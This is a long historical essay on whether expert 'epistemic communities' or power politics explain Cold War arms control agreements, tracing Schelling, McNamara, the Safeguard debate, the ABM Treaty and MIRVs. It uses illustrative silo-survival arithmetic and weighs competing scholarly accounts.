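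Schelling started from a shared interest. If both sides would gain by striking first, that alone makes war more likely, so each may do well to give up some of its capacity for surprise attack if the other does the same. This requires no trust and may not require a treaty. The superpowers had by then stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without signing one, each apparently expecting that if it resumed, the other would too. But an unwritten bargain works only if the rival understands its purpose. A government that spends more on well-protected missiles may be trying to make war less likely, while its rival may see only more missiles. Schelling therefore wanted Washington to explain its strategy at home clearly enough for Moscow to understand it too.

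He gave a simple example of why information matters. Suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If each knows the other has 200 (the figures here are invented), both can stop at 200. If one knows only that its rival has between 200 and 1,000, it needs 500 to feel safe, and the rival then has to respond.

Schelling was less sure of his programme than many of his later admirers were. He expected experts to disagree about particular weapons, and their analysis to go out of date before diplomats could sign an agreement. For example, a satellite welcomed one year because it gave warning of an attack might be seen the next year as an aid to targeting. He also said it was an open question whether the Russians were interested.

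In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin, a political scientist in his early twenties, published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, calls their formulation the classical Cold War logic of arms control. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article also published in 1961, Schelling presented the subject as an extension of traditional strategy to include working with potential enemies. A 1970 article in The Harvard Crimson made a similar point as a criticism, describing the two men's work at Harvard as confined within American arms policy.

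### The arithmetic of stability

An example with invented numbers shows why the specialists cared so much about which forces would survive an attack. The earlier comparison of missiles with one and three warheads assumed that two warheads always destroy a silo, but in practice some warheads fail. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

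If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must fire all its missiles to hit every silo. On average, this destroys 800 of the victim's missiles and leaves 200, while the attacker has none left.

If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo. A silo then survives only if both fail, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The attack takes 2,000 warheads, carried by 667 missiles.

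| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 200 | 40 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 333 |
| Missiles destroyed per missile fired | 0.8 | 1.44 |

The last row matters most. If its value is below one, the attacker uses up its own force faster than it destroys the enemy's. If the value is above one, each side does better by striking first, and each knows that the other can make the same calculation.

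Suppose each missile again carries a single warhead, but the attacker now has a defence that stops 75 per cent of incoming missiles. Only 50 of the victim's 200 surviving missiles get through. To threaten the attacker with 200 arriving missiles as before, the victim needs 800 to survive, four times as many.

The victim could keep 800 missiles after an attack by building 600 more, provided that the attacker stays at 1,000. The attack would then reach 1,000 of the 1,600 silos and destroy 800, leaving 800. But the attacker may well build another 600 missiles to cover the new silos. Once it can aim at every silo again, only a fifth survive, and the victim needs 4,000 missiles to be sure of keeping 800. Both sides will have spent heavily, and the threat will be the same as before.

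These results depend on assumptions about the cost and location of the defence. If interceptors cost much less than the missiles needed to overwhelm them, the victim may lose the race, and a government might reasonably prefer to build the defence. Interceptors around cities weaken the other side's retaliation, whereas interceptors around silos help one's own missiles survive and can make a first strike less attractive. Schelling had mentioned this possibility in 1960. The shared theory therefore gave clearer advice about defending cities than about defending missiles.

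### The experts take office

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in January 1961 that Kennedy had chosen Wiesner as his science adviser. McGeorge Bundy, a Harvard dean, became national security adviser, and the economist Carl Kaysen soon joined his staff. Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, hired several RAND economists. John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor and friend of Schelling's, took charge of arms control at the Pentagon.

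In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Hubert Humphrey, who had written the *Daedalus* essay on how the government should organise itself for arms control, championed the bill in the Senate. The agency's name included the goals of both factions, arms control and disarmament.

These appointments show that the experts had access to government, but not that they influenced policy. In the same month, Kennedy presented the United Nations with a plan for general and complete disarmament, the approach Schelling wanted to replace. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that "fantasy and pretense" about such plans had marked the start of the decade. Kennedy's White House advisers also doubted that the country needed as many new missiles as the Pentagon wanted, but the administration still settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The experts generally had more success with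 proposals that cost little and did not threaten a large programme.

### The hotline

In his 1960 essay, Schelling proposed that the superpowers arrange in advance how they would communicate after an accident or false alarm, so that they would at least have the same idea about "who gets in touch with whom". He also wanted inspectors stationed within a few hours' travel of likely trouble spots, so that each government could check the other's assurances. As an adviser to the Kennedy administration, he then pressed for a direct link, and American diplomats proposed one at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962.

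The idea of a hotline made little progress until the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered terms. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter circuit rather than the red telephone shown in films.

The sequence is close to the one Haas describes, in which an expert has an idea, a shock makes leaders feel the need for it, and they adopt the existing proposal. Adler bases his account on William Ury's book *Beyond the Hotline* and on interviews. However, Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had campaigned for the same thing since 1960 without any strategic theory, and after the Cuban crisis anybody could see what was wrong with a twelve-hour delay. Washington and Moscow would probably have set up some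 kind of link without Schelling. The specialists contributed by having the proposal ready, and perhaps by getting it adopted sooner.

### McNamara changes his mind

McNamara is a better test because he had no stake in arms control theory. He had been president of the Ford Motor Company, and he hired the RAND economists largely to bring the Pentagon's budget under control. If he came to want something new because of what they and the scientists taught him, his is close to the kind of case the theory needs.

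McNamara did change his mind, though not directly. In 1962 he announced that in a nuclear war the United States would aim mainly at military forces and try to spare cities, an idea that also came from a RAND strategist, William Kaufmann. Within a few years he was emphasising the ability to retaliate after any attack, and by 1967 he was warning of "a kind of mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all nuclear weaponry". He described an action and reaction much like the one in the arithmetic above, in which each side's precautions lead the other to build more weapons.

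McNamara also had a more ordinary reason to change. If American missiles had to cover every Soviet missile, the Air Force could ask for more whenever Moscow built more. The experts probably did teach him something, but a fixed requirement for retaliation also gave him grounds to refuse those requests.

Outside the government, Wiesner and York argued in a 1964 *Scientific American* article that both superpowers were becoming militarily stronger but less secure, and that this dilemma had "no technical solution". Wiesner had been presidential science adviser and York had been head of Pentagon research, so it was hard to dismiss them as amateurs. Nitze called the article "outrageous, an incitement, an example of dirty pool".

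In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an interceptor missile, which Western analysts named Galosh. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted a missile defence too, and in 1966 Congress voted money for one, which Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had not requested. The following January he arranged for President Johnson to hear from the current and former science advisers and heads of Pentagon research. None of them recommended a defence against a Soviet attack. In June McNamara argued against missile defences in a meeting with the Soviet premier at Glassboro, New Jersey.

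Yet in September 1967 McNamara announced a small missile defence system, Sentinel, in the same speech in which he explained why a large one would be futile. Sentinel was to have fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii, officially to protect the country against China. Halperin, who had by then moved to the Pentagon, later published a study that attributed the decision to bureaucratic and domestic politics. So a leading member of the community did not think its arguments had settled the matter, even though McNamara largely agreed with them.

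Halperin had more success with the agenda for negotiations. In the summer of 1968, as a deputy assistant secretary of defence, he led the drafting of an American position for the SALT talks that would have frozen the number of missile launchers and limited each side to the same number of defensive launchers. Satellites could do most of the checking, so Moscow would not have to admit inspectors. The Joint Chiefs acquiesced. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August postponed the talks, but the agreements of 1972 resembled the 1968 position in outline.

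The plan did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was preparing to put three on each of roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which is close to the case in the right-hand column of the table. By the community's reasoning, multiple warheads were at least as dangerous as missile defence. The government had adopted only the part of the theory that its armed services would accept, and Halperin would probably have lost the support of the Joint Chiefs if he had tried to stop the new warheads.

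### The fight over Safeguard

By early 1969, people in several American suburbs were protesting after learning that Sentinel would put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In March, President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to defend Minuteman silos.

At congressional hearings that spring, scientists testified against a weapon the president wanted. Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about ninety per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on such matters opposed it. Michael Brenner, a political scientist whom Adler cites, thought the testimony worked because the witnesses separated the questions science could answer from those that needed judgement. In Brenner's view, they discredited the administration's simple view that more arms meant more security.

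The hearings also divided the people who had created the theory. Wohlstetter supported Safeguard and disputed the calculations of the chemist George Rathjens, who opposed it. Donald Brennan, the guest editor of the *Daedalus* issue, also wrote in favour of missile defence. Nitze lobbied Congress for it, with some of Wohlstetter's graduate students as interns. Saying that these men had left the community or never belonged to it would make agreement among its members true by definition. They could all cite the theory in their support, because Safeguard was supposed to protect missiles, and on paper that helps a second strike. Its opponents had to argue that it would not work, or that its radars could become the basis of a larger system that covered cities.

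In August 1969 the opponents of missile defence lost in the Senate by one vote. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, reports that he traced their campaign to disenchantment with the Vietnam War. Nitze was not a neutral observer, but the timing partly supports him. Wiesner and York were already arguing against missile defence three years earlier, when Congress was pressing McNamara to build one. By 1969 the war and the protests had grown, and senators were more willing to listen.

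Still, suburban anger does not fully explain why half the Senate opposed Safeguard, since Nixon had moved the planned interceptors away from most cities. The senators needed a reason to believe that voting against a defence was not reckless, and the scientists gave them one. The close vote also made it doubtful that Congress would ever pay for a nationwide system, so Nixon would give up little by agreeing to a treaty that banned one. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nixon wanted Safeguard mainly as a bargaining chip.

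### What Adler claims and what he concedes

Adler credits the community with ten contributions, which overlap:

1. It created an intellectual climate favourable to arms control.
2. Its members produced the technical knowledge that arms control required.
3. They drew attention to the scope for cooperation and gave the superpowers reasons to cooperate.
4. They helped to create groups with a vested interest in arms control.
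5. They raised public awareness, which eventually became public support.
6. They helped to persuade Congress of the value of particular agreements.
7. They proposed a coherent agenda for negotiation and helped think through bargaining positions on the ABM Treaty.
8. They worked out rules, means of verification, reviews and conditions for withdrawal.
9. Many of them became full partners of politicians, administrators and officers in making policy.
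10. They helped to carry the ideas to the Soviet Union.

The second, seventh and eighth contributions are the best supported, because they concern work that can be traced to particular people. The first and third are much harder to test. Someone who accepts that there was such a climate may also think it did harm. The historian Benjamin Wilson, whose book is the subject of the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), argues that these advisers protected existing arrangements and closed off more radical change. The fourth contribution is a problem for the theory, because if arms control lasted by giving people jobs and budgets, then interests were preserving it, even if ideas had started it.

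Adler does not claim that the experts alone produced the 1972 treaty. He lists other reasons why Soviet leaders signed a strategic arms agreement. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology and saw that missiles with several warheads were coming. They wanted to secure their new parity with the United States and, if possible, improve their position in areas the agreements left open. They also hoped to project power, strengthen détente (the easing of tension with the West), and save money for the civilian economy.

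A country that is behind in missile defence has good reason to want a ban, whatever it thinks about strategic stability. It is harder to explain why the United States, which was ahead, agreed to one. Adler argues that American leaders had come to see a nationwide defence as dangerous. The other possible explanation is that after August 1969 they did not expect Congress to pay for it.

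## The case that power and interest explain the treaties

The Senate vote of August 1969 helps explain only the ABM Treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) offers a broader rival to Adler's account, one that also covers the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The historian James Cameron thinks American and Soviet leaders used arms control to protect a world they dominated together, because they feared that its breakdown would bring war. They saw threats in a West German bomb, the spread of nuclear weapons to many other countries, and allies and voters who were tiring of the Cold War. Cameron accepts that stability mattered, but doubts that it can explain why the talks began or what they produced.

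### Germany, the bomb and restless allies

In 1958 and again in 1961, Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave Berlin. Cameron follows Marc Trachtenberg, who thinks Soviet leaders made these demands because they feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and then try to reverse the division of the country. Many people instead took the demands as a test of American nerve. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union might treat a West German nuclear force as grounds for war. By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a trade in which West Germany would renounce nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would guarantee Western rights in Berlin, but he was unwilling to force this on an ally.

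The test ban of 1963 achieved much the same result without singling out West Germany. A country without the bomb that signed the treaty would find it far harder to develop one, because it could not test in the atmosphere. American and Soviet officials also linked the treaty informally to Berlin. West Germany would have less reason to arm if Moscow left West Berlin alone, and arming would risk West Berlin's safety.

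The theory of stability does not easily explain this treaty. A ban on atmospheric tests did not protect bombers or missiles from surprise attack, and both sides could go on improving their warheads underground. McNamara told the Senate that the ban might widen the American lead, since the United States was better at underground testing. Many specialists favoured a test ban, but their support does not show why Kennedy wanted one.

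The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the theory even less well. If two rivals are safer when both have missiles that can survive an attack, it is not obvious why a third country should go without them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might be good for peace, because their destructive power makes leaders cautious (summarised in Knopf, 2018, *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*).

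Great powers had a simpler reason to object, since a small nuclear force helps a weak state resist pressure from a strong one. McNamara estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon acquire the bomb. One of them, China, tested its first bomb in October 1964. An official committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, then warned that if states such as India and Egypt followed, the United States would lose influence in Asia and the Middle East, and eventually in Europe.

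The compromise that made the treaty possible was also about alliances. The United States quietly let lapse a plan for a fleet of missile ships with crews drawn from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union stopped pressing for wording that would have forbidden American allies to train with American nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers did not commit to any specific cuts in their own arsenals. Hedley Bull, one of the founding theorists of arms control, wrote in 1976 that the agreements of this period served the superpowers' joint interest in "the existing distribution of power".

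A specialist could answer that more nuclear states mean more chances of an accident, or of a regional war that draws in the superpowers. American officials did worry about this, but a president could see the danger without a mathematical model.

Cameron attributes SALT mainly to politics at home and among allies. By late 1970 Nixon had made no progress towards peace in Vietnam or an opening to China, and the arms talks had stalled too. The White House needed a success, so it sped up the talks, and in May 1971 the two governments agreed on the outline of a deal. The theory of stability can't explain that timing, because the case for limiting missile defences was no stronger in 1971 than a year earlier.

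After the 1972 summit, Nixon told Congress that the agreements reduced fear "by reducing the causes of fear". Cameron describes this as Schelling's argument adapted for a wider audience. But Nixon privately believed that only American strength kept the whole world from going communist. A speech that repeats the experts' reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the speaker acted on it.

Cameron's case is strongest for the test ban, because the two governments discussed the German question while they negotiated it. His case is weaker for SALT, since almost any agreement would have pleased a war-weary public. He also admits that the strategy looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time.

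### What the Pentagon wanted from the ABM Treaty

Officials in the same government could support a treaty for incompatible reasons. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces three purposes to three beliefs about what causes war. People who blame the groups that profit from war, such as arms manufacturers, want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward whoever shoots first want stability, through permanent limits on those weapons. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, through limits that keep the aggressor behind for as long as the limits are useful.

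Nixon's administration was divided over whether to seek stability or advantage. Gerard Smith, who led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American delegation at SALT, thought missile defences would upset the balance with Moscow and wanted to ban them. William Rogers, the secretary of state, agreed. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American computers and electronics to produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build, and wanted to build all twelve planned Safeguard sites.

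After the Senate vote, Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites soon. They began to favour a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to the number of sites that Congress would allow the United States. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites for each side, and Moscow accepted in principle.

Laird and Packard's next moves suggest that they had not come to share the experts' view. That summer the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites if they protected missile fields, and in 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Later it proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, while the Soviet Union would keep only its defence around Moscow. By Schelling's reasoning, protecting silos might make both sides safer if both did it, but Laird and Packard wanted it only for the United States.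 Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected the idea because they thought Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

Laird and Packard did win some concessions in the text. The treaty allowed testing at agreed ranges and research into new kinds of defence, and it let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Adler counts conditions for withdrawal among the community's contributions, but Maurer found that supporters of stability thought the clause unnecessary and that officials in the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff insisted on it. The 1963 test ban already contained a similar clause, so specialists may still have worked out the wording.

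This largely explains why the United States accepted a ban on a technology in which it was ahead. Smith and Rogers wanted the treaty for roughly the reasons Adler gives. Laird and Packard wanted to restrain Moscow until Congress was willing to spend more. Nixon probably needed the support of both camps.

### The weapon that SALT I left alone

Missiles with several warheads, known as MIRVs, are a good test case because the two explanations predict different things about them. A government that had accepted the experts' arithmetic would have tried hard to ban them, while one seeking advantage would have limited whatever its rival did well and left its own best weapon unrestricted.

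SALT I looks more like the work of a government seeking advantage. It froze Soviet land-based launchers at 1,618, well above the American number, when the Soviet Union was building quickly and Congress was reluctant to fund new American programmes. It did not limit warheads, and the Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 on multiple-warhead missiles when the agreement expired in 1977. That is nearly two for each Soviet land-based launcher, though not all of them would be accurate enough to destroy a silo. With launchers frozen, every added warhead worsened the ratio of warheads to launchers that the experts worried about.

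In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger later gave three reasons for going ahead with multiple warheads. They were the only funded offensive programme that could answer the Soviet build-up. American officials doubted that Soviet warheads would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. And Moscow had ignored hints that the two sides might discuss a ban. The second reason is close to the experts' own reasoning, but it considers only the Soviet threat to American silos. The experts' problem also included the risk that accurate American warheads could tempt Soviet leaders to fire first in a crisis, even if Soviet warheads were inaccurate.

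Military pressure is another possible reason. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) debate its extent in *Roundtable XXIII-11*. One of them, the political scientist Charles Glaser, quotes Smith's memoir. Smith says that to control multiple warheads, leaders in both capitals would have had to take very difficult positions against their own armed forces, and might have lost military support for SALT as a whole. Kissinger reportedly decided early on to pursue limits on missile defence but not on multiple warheads, because of "what the traffic would bear". Smith also reports that Kissinger said he favoured a ban if it could be verified. Verification was difficult because satellites can count silos but can't see how many warheads a missile carries.

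In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks". He thought the 1972 agreements were sound, but that negotiators had since argued over numbers of weapons and neglected accuracy, speed and the number of warheads for each target. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that he also thought the negotiations often seemed to drive the arms race. Nixon, for example, wanted as many programmes as possible under way so he would have something to trade.

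The trouble probably began earlier than Schelling thought, since the agreements he admired had already left countries free to put multiple warheads on a missile. His complaint is also a problem for Adler, because if the experts had changed what American leaders wanted, those leaders should have kept applying the theory when the next dangerous weapon appeared.

### The search for an edge after 1972

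The political scientist Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders never accepted the theory. His main target is mutually assured destruction, the idea that competition becomes pointless once each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, credits Green with detailed evidence that American policymakers did not act as if they believed this between 1969 and 1979. They thought the United States was better at technology and the Soviet Union better at building in quantity, so they used treaties to cap numbers and worked on more accurate missiles and on finding Soviet submarines.

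Green cites a 1972 National Security Council study which found that improved Minuteman missiles might leave the Soviet Union with only 35 land-based missiles after an attack. Green also reports that James Schlesinger, secretary of defence under Nixon and Ford, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder. A member of Adler's community would be unlikely to say that with approval. The armed services were not solely to blame, because Green found that they often resisted civilian plans for fighting a limited nuclear war.

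Glaser, whose theory the book attacks, replies that the officials in these documents liked accurate weapons but seldom asked how much damage the surviving Soviet weapons would do to the United States. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that Green attacks a straw man. Both criticisms have some merit, but neither does much to support Adler's argument, because if officials pursued these weapons without careful calculation, they were not following the experts' calculations either.

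Green and Cameron disagree about why Washington wanted an edge. Cameron thinks it was largely to reassure allies, who might otherwise have built their own bombs. Green agrees that allies mattered, but told Talmadge and colleagues that he had found only some direct evidence of officials in the 1970s linking allies' confidence to the balance of long-range weapons. The allies often cared more about the weapons in Europe.

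In the exchange that Mahnken introduced, Green also concedes that his theory can only partly explain McNamara, who kept developing multiple warheads but eventually adopted an approach to arms control consistent with mutually assured destruction. This helps Adler's case, since McNamara had hired some of the experts and listened to others, and Adler would therefore expect him to be an exception to Green's theory.

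### Coalitions and protest

*Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (Sebenius, 1992) criticised the theory from inside the special issue. James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, describes an epistemic community as a coalition of "believers" whose main interest is growing until it can win. Any influence it has must ultimately come through bargaining, yet he found practically no theory of bargaining in the work of Haas and his colleagues. Sebenius would look at the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that all the parties prefer to no deal. Experts have influence if they change where the parties think that zone lies.

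In the ABM talks, for example, the belief that missile defences are dangerous implied a low limit, but bargaining settled whether the United States would have one site for each Soviet site or four. In Sebenius's terms, Smith and Rogers won on missile defence because the Senate vote brought Laird and Packard into their coalition, and no comparable coalition formed against multiple warheads. Sebenius thinks power and knowledge are bound together in a negotiation, and that analysts are wrong to treat them as competing explanations.

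Protesters were another part of the coalition. Knopf studied the movements against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s, against missile defences in the late 1960s and for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. He had joined the freeze movement as a student. He concluded that protest can put arms control, and sometimes a particular proposal, on the agenda, and can help a president win Senate ratification. Eisenhower had little enthusiasm for a test ban, but protests at home and abroad over radioactive fallout led his administration to give it priority.

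The treaty that Kennedy signed fits this explanation well. It ended only the tests that had alarmed the public, as one would expect if fallout was the main concern. But Knopf also found that protesters had little effect on the details once serious negotiations began. Somebody else had to work those out, and the experts were the obvious choice.

### How Adler's defenders can answer

Haas would say that this argument takes interests for granted. Smith and Laird served the same president and considered the same interceptors, but one saw them as a danger to the United States and the other as an American advantage. A historian who says that the treaty served American interests still has to explain whose idea of those interests prevailed. This reply is persuasive on missile defence but weak on Germany, because Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and would have feared a German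 bomb without any specialist's advice.

Defenders can also cite the treaties' terms. The ABM Treaty banned a nationwide defence, limited the power of certain radars and set rules for testing anti-aircraft missiles, so that neither side could secretly turn them into missile defences. These provisions follow from the experts' reasoning and drew on their technical knowledge. However, an official who wanted only to hold back the Soviet Union would also have had good reason to want strict rules against cheating. The better evidence for Adler is that the ban on nationwide defence applied equally to the side that was ahead, though even that owed something to Soviet bargaining and opinion in the Senate.

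Multiple warheads need a different answer, and Adler's idea of selection provides one. *The emergence of cooperation* sets his evolutionary approach against structural realism, the theory that the distribution of power among states explains how they behave. Selection means that leaders drop some expert ideas, so one dropped idea does not refute him. But if leaders kept only the ideas that suited their existing interests, then the experts supplied the options and leaders chose among them based on those interests. The experts would still have had influence, since leaders can't choose an option nobody has thought of, but less than if they had changed what the government wanted.

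### Which documents would decide it

Private papers from just before and after someone changed position would be far better evidence than speeches. For the ABM Treaty, the most useful are those that Laird and Packard wrote in the autumn of 1969. They would support Maurer's reading if they show that the two men backed a low limit because Congress would not fund a bigger system, and Adler's if they show that the men had begun to argue that a large defence would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. The second is unlikely, because they later demanded four American sites to one Soviet site.

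For multiple warheads, the evidence would be in the studies officials prepared for Nixon before the April 1970 proposals, and in any record of his response. He may have understood the experts' warning and decided that the American lead was worth the risk, which would support the explanation from interest. If instead he wanted a ban but gave up because nobody could find an acceptable way to verify it, the experts had influenced his goal, even though he did not achieve it.

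The instructions to the American negotiators who went to Moscow in July 1963 could do the same for the test ban. Prominent mention of Germany and the spread of the bomb would support Cameron's account, prominent mention of fallout would support Knopf's, and heavy emphasis on the danger of surprise attack would support Adler's.

Sebenius's approach suggests looking for internal papers that state the worst terms a government would accept. Suppose a historian found one written before a briefing by the scientists and one written after it, and nothing important about Congress, the budget or Soviet forces had changed in the meantime. The difference between the two papers would roughly measure the experts' effect. American archives may hold such a pair, but Maurer warns that historians have few documents of any kind from the Soviet side.

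## The case that expert knowledge was itself political

Several critics doubt that historians can tell a technical argument from a political one, because they think politics had already affected which questions the experts studied, what the experts accepted as proof and which of them officials listened to. This view does not require that the experts lied or that governments ignored them. If the critics are right, private papers cannot show whether experts or interests moved a president.

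### Winners, losers and the definition

Haas's definition sets no threshold for how much the members of a community must agree. Adler counted the arms controllers as one community although they disagreed about why nations arm. Haas, however, left out of the Mediterranean community several groups of scientists who shared some of its causal beliefs. If researchers can choose the threshold after they know the outcome, they will find a community behind almost any international agreement.

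Researchers may also identify the members of an epistemic community by looking for people who had influence. In a note to her review of the field, Cross points out that the American government initially selected the arms control experts Adler studied, which makes their influence on the government harder to show.

A harder problem is that the experts who lost also had a theory of cause and effect, shared values and a policy they wanted governments to adopt. These were William Borden's followers, who thought nuclear wars could be won. If they fit the definition of an epistemic community as well as the arms controllers did, belonging to one can't explain why the arms controllers prevailed in 1972. The obvious alternative explanations are political.

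Cross collects similar doubts from other scholars. David Toke and Ronald Krebs both think that researchers who study epistemic communities assume too easily that experts can reach decision-makers. Toke adds that governments may know more than outside specialists about managing a crisis. Krebs grants that specialists may dominate on technical questions, including the details of using military force, but doubts that leaders get their basic picture of world politics from them. He also suspects that some experts pursue their own careers or repeat their country's strategic assumptions.

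### Cohesion as a matter of degree

Cross wants to rescue the concept by dropping the idea that a community either exists or does not. She proposes that communities vary in cohesion, and that the more cohesive ones are more likely to persuade governments. A researcher would judge cohesion by four things:

- **Selection and training:** how hard it is to enter the group, and how similar the members' preparation is.
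- **Meetings:** how often members see each other, especially informally and in small groups.
- **Professional norms:** whether they agree on how to conduct a discussion and reach a consensus.
- **Common culture:** whether they identify with one another and have a sense of shared purpose.

A group need not score highly on all four. The American arms controllers, for example, would score highly on meetings, since they attended the same summer studies and Cambridge seminars for years, but lower on training, because they included physicists, economists and lawyers.

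This is an improvement because researchers can measure cohesion before they know whether a group succeeded, and can use the same measures to explain failures. But cohesion is not evidence of knowledge, since lobbyists can be cohesive too, and experts who lost an argument may have been as close to one another as those who won.

Cross also extends the concept to people few would call scientists. The generals and admirals who represent their countries on the European Union's military committee told her that they agree easily on advice because their training and careers overlap. When their governments send rigid instructions that conflict with an existing consensus, senior officers often stay away from the meeting and have their deputies read the instructions out. She found similar habits among ambassadors to the Union. In Adler's account, diplomats only passed on the ideas of national experts.

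These officials plainly do more than obey orders, but it is less clear that shared knowledge explains their behaviour. People who meet every week and value compromise may agree without sharing a theory of cause and effect. Cross replies that a group's knowledge matters if society recognises it, even if nobody has proved it. She cites the arms controllers, whose audience treated an untested theory as proven. She is probably right about how influence works, but her reply concedes much of the critics' case, because if recognition is enough, politics helps to decide what counts as knowledge.

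### How many missiles would survive

At the 1969 Senate hearings on Safeguard, experts disagreed in unusually precise terms. Senators wanted to know whether the 1,000 Minuteman missiles needed defending against the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile that might carry several warheads. George Rathjens calculated that about a quarter of the Minuteman force would survive an attack by the SS-9s the Pentagon expected, leaving a president about 250 missiles to retaliate with. Albert Wohlstetter calculated that about 5 per cent would survive, leaving about 50.

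The two men used much the same arithmetic but disagreed about the inputs. An example with invented numbers shows how much the inputs matter. Suppose 500 missiles with three warheads each attack 1,000 silos, and one missile in five fails. The attacker aims one warhead at every silo and a second at half of them. If the attacker can detect the failures in time and reassign their targets to other missiles, which the specialists called reprogramming, the 1,200 working warheads can cover every silo, with 200 left over.

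| Minuteman missiles that survive | A working warhead destroys its silo 80% of the time | A working warhead destroys its silo 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without reprogramming | About 245 | About 150 |
| With reprogramming | About 170 | About 40 |

Neither change looks extreme, but together they cut the number of survivors to a sixth.

Rathjens thought reprogramming was the main difference between his analysis and Wohlstetter's. The physicist Richard Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1969, accepted that reprogramming was possible in principle but doubted that Moscow would rely on it, because the SS-9 might need hours of mechanical adjustment before it could take new targets. The Pentagon had rejected a proposal to give Minuteman this ability. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, who defended Wohlstetter's work, replied that he had reached nearly the same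 result without reprogramming. He had used Rathjens's own figure for the size of each warhead and an intelligence estimate of how many such warheads an SS-9 could carry. They wrote that Safeguard's opponents had never answered this point.

The experts also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could destroy the missiles and the bombers in one attack. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive well before missiles from Soviet territory. If Moscow launched both kinds at once, explosions at the bomber bases would warn the Minuteman crews to fire. If it timed them to land together, the earlier launches from Soviet territory would warn the bomber crews to take off. Hoeber and McGarvey suggested that submarines could also fire at the missile fields to keep Minuteman in its silos until the main attack arrived. They thought the timing would be no harder than that of Japan's attacks on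 29 targets in December 1941. Garwin thought that a single submarine out of position would ruin the plan.

### The verdict of 1971

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), of which he was a member, to examine professional conduct in the debate. Operations research uses mathematical analysis to improve decisions, and it grew largely out of military work in the Second World War. Rathjens, Jerome Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg, who were not members, refused to take part.

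ORSA published its report in September 1971, with guidelines for the profession and 63 pages on the debate. Its committee found many lapses, mostly by Safeguard's opponents. For instance, the three men had counted the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites as the cost of defending Minuteman, although the system had other purposes.

The society's journal then printed nineteen letters under the title *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Some readers praised the society's courage. Others thought it had no right to judge nonmembers. Three veteran government advisers, George Kistiakowsky, Herbert Scoville and Herbert York, complained that the committee had examined the points Wohlstetter suggested and ignored the questions before Congress, which were whether the country needed Safeguard and whether it would work. The journal's editor, Hugh Miser, replied that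 nobody had shown any of the findings to be wrong, and that the three men had seen the draft and declined to comment. Five of the thirteen members of ORSA's council had opposed publication.

Miser had a point, but a report can be accurate in every detail and still favour one side through its choice of question. Douglas Brooks, a member who liked the guidelines, thought the committee had made this mistake. The United States also had bombers and missile submarines, so small differences in the number of surviving Minutemen hardly affected its ability to retaliate. The committee itself said near the end of its analysis that the debate had failed to address this point.

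The committee also proposed that supporters of a missile defence need only show that it would be desirable in some reasonable set of future circumstances, while opponents must show that it would be undesirable in all of them. Garwin answered that almost any insurance policy would pay off in some circumstances, and that a buyer needs to know how likely those are and what the policy costs. The Soviet Union could also choose the circumstances Safeguard would face, by building more missiles or attacking the two radars on which the defence of Minuteman depended.

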